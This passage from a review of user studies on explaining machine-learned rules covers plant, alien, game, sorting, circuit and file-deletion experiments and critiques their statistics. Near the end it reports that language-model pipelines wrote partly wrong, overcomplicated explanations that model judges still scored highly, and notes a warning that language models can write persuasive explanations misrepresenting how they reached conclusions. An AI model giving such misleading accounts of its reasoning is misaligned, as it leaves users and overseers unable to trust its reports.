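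Muggleton and colleagues describe the result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and King also credits them with it. The description fits the criterion, since the students could apply a rule that almost none of them could find. But the students were trained to read Prolog, and the rules contained the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people without this training would benefit. Muggleton and colleagues add that the effect depends on the machine first learning a good rule.

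For the question of grouping, the form of the rules matters most. The students saw four rules, one for each way of combining `q1` and `q2` in two steps. The first was

`exothermic(X, Y) ← q1(X, Z), q1(Z, Y)`

Together, the four rules are a flat explanation with 12 atoms and no intermediate concept. The improvement is therefore evidence for showing people learned rules, and not for grouping the conditions in them. Metagol is able to invent predicates, and an explanation with one would have needed only 7 atoms:

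```
exothermic(X, Y) ← p1(X, Z), p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y) ← q1(X, Y)
p1(X, Y) ← q2(X, Y)
```

A pair is exothermic if two reactions of either type lead from the first substance to the second. The experiment had no third group reading this version, so it did not test grouping on a relation that the students did not recognise from everyday life.

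## Experiments: merging, removing and defining conditions

The family experiment changed an explanation by adding a concept. Two simpler changes are merging alternative conditions into one and removing conditions that make no difference to the cases at hand. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested both on people who had to classify plants from memory. Two other groups of experiments let readers look at the rules, and compared rules that define new concepts with rules that write out the conditions in full.

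### When a condition is irrelevant

Saribatur and colleagues illustrate the idea with rules about which flowers have a scent. In the notation used for trains, they are:

```
needs_water(X) ← lives_in_water(X)
needs_water(X) ← lives_in_mud(X)
scented(X) ← spiky_leaves(X), needs_water(X), large_head(X)
```

A flower has a large head if its head is larger than its leaves. The rules have to classify three flowers:

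| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Large head | Scented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spiky | water | yes | yes |
| 2 | spiky | mud | no | no |
| 3 | spiky | sand | yes | no |

All three have spiky leaves, so this condition can't help to tell them apart and can be left out. Water and mud lead to the same conclusion, so a single condition can replace them:

```
needs_water(X) ← lives_in_water_or_mud(X)
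scented(X) ← needs_water(X), large_head(X)
```

The formal test for such a change is

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

P is the set of rules and F the facts about one flower. AS stands for the answer sets, which here are the facts together with everything that follows from them. The simplification m replaces merged conditions with the new one and deletes removed ones. The left side applies the original rules and then simplifies the result, while the right side simplifies the rules and facts before applying the rules. Conditions are irrelevant for a set of cases if both sides agree for every case in the set.

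For flower 1, both sides give "lives in water or mud", "large head", "needs water" and "scented". Merging sand with water and mud would fail the test, because flower 3 would then need water and count as scented.

For flowers outside the chosen set, merging conditions is safer than removing them. Water and mud have the same effect in these rules, so merging them never changes which flowers count as scented. Removing the spiky-leaves condition is harmless only as long as every flower has spiky leaves. If a fourth flower had smooth leaves, a large head and a watery habitat, the original rules would classify it as unscented and the simplified ones as scented.

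### The plant experiment

The researchers recruited participants online and assigned each to one of four groups. The first group received full explanations, the second received explanations with merged conditions, the third with the irrelevant conditions removed, and the fourth with both changes.

Every participant worked through three kinds of plant: flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Each plant had six attributes. For each kind, participants studied two explained examples from the target class. They then classified six new plants, three of which belonged to the class, with no explanation on the screen. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

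A full explanation for a slow-growing cactus is that it is adaptive (because it has many arms and is short), is not leaf-like in shape (because it is flattened and padded), has few spines, has flowers and has a thick stem.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Answer time |
|---|---|---|
| Merging vs full explanation | higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference reported |
| Merging and removal vs full explanation | higher (p = 0.016) | shorter (p = 0.018) |
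| Merging and removal vs merging alone | no significant difference reported | shorter (p = 0.017) |
| Removal vs full explanation | no significant difference reported | no significant difference reported |

The evidence on accuracy is promising but not strong. The overall test across the four groups barely reached significance (p = 0.049). The p-value of 0.009 for merging matches a t-test that isn't corrected for the six comparisons between groups. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, would raise it to about 0.054 and that of the other accuracy result to about 0.10. The t-value implies that merging had a large effect, about 0.9 standard deviations. But with only 19 people in each of the two groups, the true effect could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.6.

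The significant differences in time all involve the combined group. Comparing it with the merging-only group isolates the effect of removing conditions, since the two groups differed in nothing else. But removal without merging brought no significant gain in speed. The abstract's claim that removing details reduces cognitive effort is therefore too broad, because the results show this only for explanations that also had merged conditions. Some gain in speed is also unsurprising, because the researchers identified irrelevant conditions using all the plants in each domain, including the test cases, so checking a removed condition could never help participants. Conditions could not be chosen this way outside an experiment, where future cases are unknown.

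The group sizes are also a concern. The group with full explanations had 19 people, the merging group 19, the removal group 15 and the combined group 44. That makes 97, but the paper gives a final sample of 99, and the five exclusions it reports from the 103 people who finished would leave 98. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the imbalance to random assignment. But if each person had an equal chance of joining each group, the chance of any group reaching 44 out of 97 would be less than one in ten thousand. Since 157 people started and only 103 finished, more people may have dropped out of some groups than others, in which case the groups may no longer be comparable. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in age, gender or self-reported knowledge of computer science.

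The groups didn't differ significantly in confidence or in how useful they rated the explanations. Participants had some sense of when they were right, since their average confidence was 80 for correct answers and 69 for incorrect ones.

### Why merging might have helped

Saribatur and colleagues suggest that merged conditions gave participants a clearer model of the rule. A simpler possibility is that merging gave them more information. A full explanation of a flower that lives in water mentions only water, so readers can't know that mud would do just as well unless the second example happens to live in mud. The merged explanation contains "water or mud", so it describes part of the general rule as well as the case in hand. A fairer comparison would give the first group the same information, for example by showing them both rules for `needs_water`.

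Full explanations may also have misled people. In the published rule for cacti, the conditions on arms and spines accept any value, so a cactus with few arms can be as adaptive as one with many. Yet the explanation lists "many arms" and "few spines" among the reasons, and a participant could easily take them as requirements. If this was a serious problem, removing these conditions should have improved accuracy too. Accuracy did not improve significantly, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of 15 people.

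The researchers suggest two other reasons why removal alone might not have raised accuracy. The full explanations may already have been simple enough, or participants may not have realised that the remaining conditions were the ones that mattered. They compare the second possibility to identifying a Siamese cat by its eye colour without mentioning whiskers or paws, which all cats have.

Participants read the merged conditions as "water or mud", without a single name such as "wet", so any effect of merging did not depend on a good label. The experiment also didn't compare flat explanations with structured ones, because even the full explanation of the cactus includes a named intermediate concept, "adaptive".

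### Defining a concept or spelling it out

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested named concepts more directly. Participants saw rules about an alien's food preferences, observations about the alien, and a recommended meal, and had to decide whether the meal was consistent with the rules. A second version replaced meals with medicines. The researchers used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The rules stayed on screen throughout.

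One of the rules defined an alien as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing. Other rules could then use the new concept:

```
checking the news or coughing → windy
weekend and windy → fruit and grains
```

The alternative was to write out the definition wherever the concept would have appeared:

```
weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit and grains
```

The researchers expected that defining concepts explicitly would save time. To test this, they varied the number of concepts from one to five and either defined them or spelled them out. In separate experiments, they varied the number of rules (two, six or ten), the length of the rules' conclusions and how often conditions were repeated. Each of the six experiments had 100 participants. The analysis included the 452 people who passed the practice questions, except one who took more than ten minutes on a single question.

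*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with 900 new participants and two more tasks. In one, participants worked out a suitable meal or medicine themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one observation would change whether a recommendation was right. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same experiments, adds that there were always four rules besides any definitions, and that participants needed every concept to find the answer.

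Explicit definitions slowed readers down in all four experiments that tested them:

| Experiment | People analysed | Extra time with explicit definitions | Extra time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, meals | 77 | 15.3 s | 8.4 s |
| 2018, medicines | 73 | 11.8 s | 4.6 s |
| 2019, meals | 62 | 7.9 s | 5.9 s |
| 2019, medicines | 55 | 13.0 s | 6.0 s |

The figures cover correct answers only, and all remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between defined and spelled-out concepts. The odds of a correct answer were about 20% to 30% higher with explicit definitions in 2019, but accuracy was very slightly lower with them in 2018. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so most of the difficulty probably showed up as extra time.

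Part of the delay comes from the extra lines to read. With one to five concepts, explicit definitions add three lines on average. In the 2018 experiments on length, each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, so three would account for 10 or 11 seconds, most of the delay. In 2019 an extra line took only about one second, so three would account for much less than half. But readers could skip an ordinary rule that didn't apply, whereas they needed every definition. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones.

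The design also gave named concepts little chance to help. In the 2019 study, each defined concept appeared only twice in the rules. According to the saving formula for folds, a two-condition concept like "windy" shortens an explanation only if it is used at least four times. The name "windy" is also unrelated to coughing or the news, so readers had to keep looking up what it meant. A concept like "parent" might have produced a different result. Lage and colleagues recommend repeating the test with more familiar concepts and more uses of each.

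More than half of the 900 participants in 2019 failed the practice questions, which left 367 for analysis. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly good at following logical rules. Participants also rated the spelled-out versions as less difficult, but their payment was fixed, so they earned less per minute on versions that took longer. This may have affected their ratings.

Readers can like definitions even if reading them takes longer. The user study in *Explainable agency* (2024) simplified some explanations by deleting the rules that connected the premises to the conclusion, and showed the rules as footnotes in the others. Most participants commented that the rules were helpful, and the paper recommends keeping them. This finding is about what people liked, and the rules were in footnotes, which readers can ignore.

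### Remembering a rule and reading one

Merging conditions improved results in the plant experiment, while defining concepts slowed readers in the alien experiments. These findings are compatible because the explanation that did better in both cases spelled out the alternatives where the reader needed them, without giving them a name. The plant explanation used "water or mud", and the alien explanation used "checking the news or coughing". The plant experiment didn't test whether calling water and mud "wet" would have been better or worse.

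The tasks were also very different. The plant experiment took the explanation away before the test, so participants had to remember the rule and apply it to new cases. In the alien experiments, they only had to look up the relevant lines. Lage and colleagues motivate named concepts with the psychologist George Miller's work on memory, in which the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This gives a reason to expect a benefit when people have to remember a rule, but not when they can see it on the screen. The example also depends on readers already knowing the abbreviations, whereas nobody already has a concept of an alien that is "windy" when it coughs.

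Students in the family experiment could see the program too, which may be one reason the concept for "parent" made so little difference. To find out whether named concepts help memory, researchers would need to show people the same rule, either with a named concept or with the concept's conditions written out in full, then test some with the rule in view and others without it. The concept would also need a meaningful name and enough uses to make the whole explanation shorter.

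### When longer rules seem more plausible

People may also judge an explanation by whether it convinces them. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) call one rule more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. They distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which they define much as Muggleton and colleagues do.

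Two of the rules that Fürnkranz and colleagues learned for poisonous mushrooms show the difference. Under the first, a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul. This rule covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. The second requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and it covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The first rule is much easier to apply, but the researchers find the longer ones more convincing.

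An online study tested whether other people agree. Participants saw 158 pairs of learned rules, one shorter and one longer, and judged which was more plausible. The rules in a pair mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were correct about equally often. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is positive if people preferred longer rules, negative if they preferred shorter ones, and 0 if length made no difference.

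| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Tau | Tau after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Participants found longer rules more plausible for cities and mushrooms, and length made no significant difference for the other two topics. The mushroom result rests on 250 judgments of only ten pairs. The analysis treated all judgments as independent, although the same people and pairs appear repeatedly, so the p-values are probably too low. Still, there was no sign in any of the four topics that people found shorter rules more plausible.

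One possible reason is that people misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so someone who reads a rule this way will think extra conditions make it cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with a quiz that required participants to notice when two conditions could not both hold. The preference for longer rules about cities disappeared, and the one for mushrooms became weaker but remained significant. The new quiz also excluded many more people, 44% instead of 13% for mushrooms, so the change may partly be due to differences between the remaining participants and the original ones.

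They also compare the preference to the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, most people say that a woman called Linda, who cares about social justice, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. But an extra condition in the "if" part of a rule narrows the cases the rule covers and can make it more reliable in those cases, so someone who prefers the longer of two rules isn't necessarily making a mistake.

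The content of a rule's conditions seems to matter more than their number. A separate group of participants rated how relevant individual conditions were. For cities, the difference in relevance between two rules' most relevant conditions correlated with people's preference at 0.31, more strongly than length did. A longer rule is more likely to include a condition that the reader finds relevant. When participants saw how often film rules were right, they preferred the more reliable ones (tau = 0.24), but the number of films behind those figures had no measurable effect on their preference.

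These results matter for removal because a condition that holds for every member of a class can still make an explanation more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a description that also mentions its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better idea of what an elephant is. The plant experiment provides no evidence that people miss such details, since the groups gave similar ratings of usefulness. Results from other studies are mixed. In one that Fürnkranz and colleagues review, medical experts rejected learned rules because they were too short. In another, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject and harder when they didn't.

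None of this shows that adding intermediate concepts makes an explanation more plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues expect that it makes complex rules easier to understand. Their example is a rule set that decides whether an even number of five properties hold. A flat version needs 16 rules, with 96 atoms in total. Adding three concepts, which test whether an even number of the last two, three or four properties hold, reduces this to 8 rules and 24 atoms. But the only experiment they could cite on the question was the one about family relations, which had mixed results.

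*Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, a later set of slides by Fürnkranz, qualifies this expectation. Explaining why one object belongs to the class takes only one of the flat version's 16 rules, which has six atoms. A reader of the structured version has to understand all three invented concepts, so that version is easier to interpret only if each concept is interpretable. Readers in the alien experiments were in a similar position. Every question concerned a single case and required all the concepts, so they had to work through every definition and gained little from the more compact rules.

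## Experiments: teaching people with machine-learned rules

Students in the invented chemistry task did better with learned rules than with examples alone, but they could see the rules and only had to apply them. In harder tasks, explanations of learned rules have had mixed results, and in one case people did worse with them.

### Noughts and crosses in disguise

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people to win a simple game. They first ran three trials with noughts and crosses and found that explanations had no consistent effect. The adults already played well, and the pupils at a German middle school were overwhelmed by the amount of information, so the researchers disguised the game.

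The Island Game has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The islands correspond to three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses, and the resources correspond to the other five. The two games have the same winning strategy, but players of the Island Game can't see the lines.

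The rules came from MIPlain, an ILP system that learns by playing. Its background knowledge included a predicate that counts a player's pairs. A pair is two of the player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. MIPlain learned these rules for winning in one move and in two:

```
win_1(A, B) ← move(A, B), won(B)
win_2(A, B) ← move(A, B), win_2_1(B)
win_2_1(B) ← number_of_pairs(B, x, 2), number_of_pairs(B, o, 0)
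```

A is the board before the move and B is the board after it. The opponent can block only one pair at a time, so the player wins in two moves by making two pairs while the opponent has none. To win in three, the player makes a single pair and has a two-move win after the opponent blocks it. The program for a three-move win has seven rules, including the two for a two-move win.

Participants never saw invented concepts such as `win_2_1`. The researchers unfolded these concepts into their conditions, removed repeats and turned the rest into short sentences about the board on the screen. For a two-move win, the text named the two resources in which the player now had pairs and added that the opponent had no pair. For a wrong move, it gave the missing condition, such as too few pairs. The only intermediate concept in the text was "pair", which the researchers had supplied and taught to all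 participants. The experiment therefore compares explanations with practice and does not test whether structured explanations differ from flat ones in their effect.

### The explanation that did harm

Participants first chose a move in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then practised on nine positions and saw the correct answer each time. Half of the participants also received explanations during practice. Finally, all participants played rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15 positions.

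The main sample was 90 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The analysis included only the 58 whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group. This excluded people who had little room to improve and people who may have struggled with the interface.

| Length of win | Result with explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | no significant difference |
| Two moves | better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
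| Three moves | worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanation of the three-move win was harmful, meaning that it had a negative effect compared with examples alone. They write in the abstract that people did significantly worse with the explanation than without help, but in the results section they attribute the p-value of 0.005 to a fall in the explained group's own score, so it is unclear which comparison the p-value refers to. If it compares the groups, the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons would raise the p-values to 0.015 for the three-move win and 0.084 for the two-move win.

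A second sample, of students in Bamberg, showed no significant effect, but the analysis included only nine of them, two without explanations and seven with.

The researchers also asked some participants to describe the strategy behind six of their moves. For two-move wins, Mechanical Turk participants who were given explanations produced 2 good descriptions out of 37, and those who were not produced 1 out of 33. For the students, the counts were 9 out of 23 and 1 out of 9. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations improved the descriptions, but the numbers are small, and each person gave several answers.

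For three-move wins, nobody gave a good description of their moves. Yet 48% to 74% of those moves were correct, depending on the group, even though the researchers had preferred to ask about wrong and hesitant moves. People can evidently make a good decision without being able to state the rule behind it.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the three results with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on a useful explanation. The rule must be simple enough for people to learn, or the explanation does harm. Applying the rule must also take less mental work than solving the problem without it, or the explanation brings no benefit.

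The first limit depends on how many programs a learner could build from the same materials:

number of possible programs = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here n is the number of rules in the program, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of predicates available and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the total by 4 × 2³, or 32.

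| Program | Rules | Possible programs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-move win | 2 | 1,024 |
| Three-move win | 7 | about 34 billion |

From how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe, the researchers estimated a limit of two rules for the Mechanical Turk participants and four for the students, which corresponds to about a million programs. The three-move win far exceeds both limits.

For the second limit, they add up the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each cell. Finding a legal move takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer, which contains the boards before and after the move, and 1 for noting success. Counting pairs lowers the total for finding a two-move win, because the player doesn't have to imagine the opponent's replies. The rule for a one-move win doesn't lower it,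 since anyone who knows the game would look for a winning move anyway.

The window fits all three results, but they don't test it independently, because the researchers estimated the first limit from the same experiment. They also had only one rule of each kind. Three-move wins are the hardest to find, so something other than the number of rules may have caused the harm. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the strategy. For example, someone who remembers only "make one pair" will often find several moves that fit, some of which may be bad.

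Judged by the first limit, grouping makes the four-condition train rule harder to learn, unless readers already know the concepts. With four given features and one template, the flat version is one rule with four conditions, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. The version with two concepts has three rules with two conditions each, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144.

### Teaching the intermediate concept first

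One way around this is to teach the concept before the rule that uses it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a method of putting items in order. It starts with single items and merges sorted rows into longer ones until only one row is left. It merges two rows by repeatedly comparing the first item of each and moving the lighter one to the output.

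The researchers give two programs for sorting, one for a learner that already knows how to merge and one for a learner that does not. The first needs three rules and the second needs five. But merging takes three rules of its own, so the structured program has 18 atoms in total, compared with 15 for the flat one. The advantage is only that someone who can already merge has less left to learn. The researchers express this advantage by multiplying the number of remaining rules by the logarithm of the number of predicates:

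3 × ln 8 ≈ 6.2, compared with 5 × ln 6 ≈ 9.0

The structured version has eight predicates to choose from instead of six, but having fewer rules more than makes up for this.

The items were fruits with hidden weights, which participants compared two at a time on a balance scale. Half the participants learned to merge first, and the other half to sort first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on the learned rules, and the others saw only whether their answers were right. Nobody received an explanation of sorting. The analysis included the 79 people, of 124 recruited on Mechanical Turk, who scored close to the average on a reasoning test.

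The score was the rank correlation between a participant's order and the correct one. An answer of 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, with one item out of place, scores 0.66. People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant effect on merging to the second limit of the window, because the explained rule takes no less work than the way people would merge without it.

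Memory may partly explain the effect of teaching order. Everyone took the sorting test last, so the merge-first groups had practised sorting more recently than the sort-first groups, who had learned merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule this out completely, but they argue that participants also changed their strategies, which better recall would not explain.

The researchers identified these strategies by comparing each participant's sequence of weighings with those of 24 sorting algorithms. The table shows how many people used a strategy at least once.

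| Group | Strategy | In practice | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, explained | quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, not explained | merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sorting first, explained | dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, not explained | insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Quick sort and merge sort both divide a problem into smaller ones, so the researchers conclude that learning merging first helped beginners rediscover this idea. In the first group, answers that resembled quick sort also scored higher than the rest (0.83 compared with 0.73, p = 0.043).

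However, the test had eight questions and the practice had only four, so someone who used quick sort occasionally throughout would be more likely to use it at least once in the test than in practice. The table also shows only the strategy that grew most in each group. As a share of all answers, quick sort rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the first group, and merge sort rose from 2.5% to 10% in the second.

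This result modestly supports introducing "short closed car" before the rule for eastbound trains when explaining a classifier. However, the participants practised merging on several examples, and most readers of an explanation would not practise using a definition that much.

### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting experiments, the researchers wrote the templates for the explanations by hand. In 2025, the same group tested whether language models could do this work. Their pipeline has four steps:

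1. An ILP system called Hopper learns a program in stages, and later stages use the predicates invented in earlier ones.
2. Two coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder and StarCoder V2, describe the program in plain English.
3. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combines these descriptions with information about the task and writes an explanation. It also has to give each relevant predicate a new name.
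4. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini score the explanation from 1 to 10, using an answer written by a person as a reference.

All of these models are old by now.

The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electric circuit. Participants could supply power at a test point. If the bulb lit up, the fault was before that point; otherwise it was after it. The best first test divides the gates as evenly as possible. With eight gates, an even split leaves four gates to check whatever the result, while a split of one and seven may leave seven. The experiment then tested whether participants could transfer this strategy to water flow and to searching a list.

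The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who were very slow. Of the 144 who remained, 40 only practised, 62 also received explanations from the pipeline, and 42 received short explanations written by an expert. Everyone saw visual feedback on their answers, but the feedback for the two groups with explanations included extra highlighting.

| Task | p-value for a difference between the three groups |
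|---|---|
| Electric circuits | 0.32 |
| Water flow | 0.85 |
| Searching a list | 0.41 |

Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect overall. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt. In this group, people given the expert's explanations did better on circuits than both those who only practised (p = 0.046) and those given the pipeline's explanations (p = 0.038). The pipeline's explanations were no better than practice alone (p = 0.75). The researchers call these results exploratory. They divided the participants in several ways, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance.

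The model judges, by contrast, scored the pipeline's explanations of the Island Game and of merging significantly higher than the handwritten templates from the earlier experiments (p < 0.001). They could also miss serious mistakes. DeepSeek R1 wrote one explanation of the circuit task without seeing the learned program. The method in that explanation doesn't work for circuits in general, but the three judges gave the explanation 8, 6 and 9 out of 10.

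The researchers conclude that model judges' scores do not predict how much people learn. They think the pipeline's explanations were too complicated for the task, and that the scoring criteria did not penalise this. The criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, so a longer explanation could easily score higher.

The expert's one-sentence advice on choosing a test is to pick the one for which the smaller of the two groups is largest. The pipeline's explanation of the same step introduces four named strategies, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", and then gives five steps for using them. The names make sense, but the reader has to learn four more things.

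Complexity may not be the only problem. One of the explanations selected for the trial also appears to be partly wrong, so it could fail even if it were short. If the bulb lights up, the only suspects are gates whose current all goes to the test point, as the expert's answer correctly implies. The pipeline's explanation instead clears only the gates that get all their power from the test point. Both give the same answer for a simple chain of gates, but not when the bulb also needs current from a side branch. If the bulb lights up in that case, the gates on the branch must be working, but under the pipeline's explanation they remain suspects.

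In 2026, King warned more generally that language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent how they reached their conclusions. King wants AI systems for science to measurably improve what people can do, and adds that different scientists may need different explanations.

### Accepting a recommendation

People may follow a system's advice because they understand the reason for it, because they trust the system, or because they just want to get on with the work. Whether following the advice was a good decision is a separate question. *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* (Göbel et al., 2022) reports three experiments that measured acceptance and trust separately, using Dare2Del, a program that recommends files for deletion.

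The participants were students at a German university who archived theses in a fictitious library system. As they worked, Dare2Del suggested 12 files for deletion and gave a reason for six, such as that the file was a duplicate or that a newer version existed. In the second and third experiments, participants could open the list of files to check. The odds in the table come from the published regression coefficients.

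| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 33 | 73 |
| Could check the files | no | yes | yes |
| Suggestions accepted | 36% | 70% | 68% |
| Odds of acceptance with a reason | 52 times as high | 1.7 times as high | 3.1 times as high |
| Trust with a reason | no significant change | no significant change | higher |
| Uncertainty about why the file was suggested | higher (p = 0.021) | lower | lower |

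Reasons raised acceptance in all three experiments but raised trust only in the third. The effect on acceptance was by far the largest in the first experiment, where people couldn't check the reasons and didn't trust the system more when it gave them. They also felt slightly more uncertain, though the effect doesn't meet the 0.01 threshold that Göbel and colleagues recommend for testing five outcomes at once. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of trust. The researchers suspect the second experiment was too small to detect an effect on trust.

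Reasons can also lead people to reject a suggestion. In the second experiment, participants accepted suggestions to delete an item more often when the reason was that it was a duplicate than when no reason was given. They accepted suggestions less often than with no reason when the reason was that a thesis came from a foreign university outside the library network. Unlike deleting a duplicate, which left another copy, deleting one of these theses removed it for good.

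In the third experiment, participants checked the files less often, and for less time, when a suggestion came with a reason. This saves work if the system is right but makes mistakes harder to catch. Reasons affected acceptance less as participants gained experience, and by the end they accepted suggestions without a reason about as often as suggestions with one.

None of the three experiments shows whether people made better decisions. In the second, for example, the reasons were always correct, so participants never had the chance to reject a false one. Suppose instead that eight of the twelve suggestions are right and four are wrong. Without reasons, a user accepts five of the right ones and rejects all four wrong ones, making nine correct decisions. With convincing reasons, the same user accepts all twelve. Acceptance more than doubles, and trust may rise too, but only eight decisions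 are correct, and four files that should have stayed are deleted.

The experiments don't measure understanding either. Participants rated how uncertain they felt about why Dare2Del had suggested deleting a file, and people can feel certain about a rule they have misunderstood. A direct test would be to show participants new files and ask which ones Dare2Del would suggest deleting.
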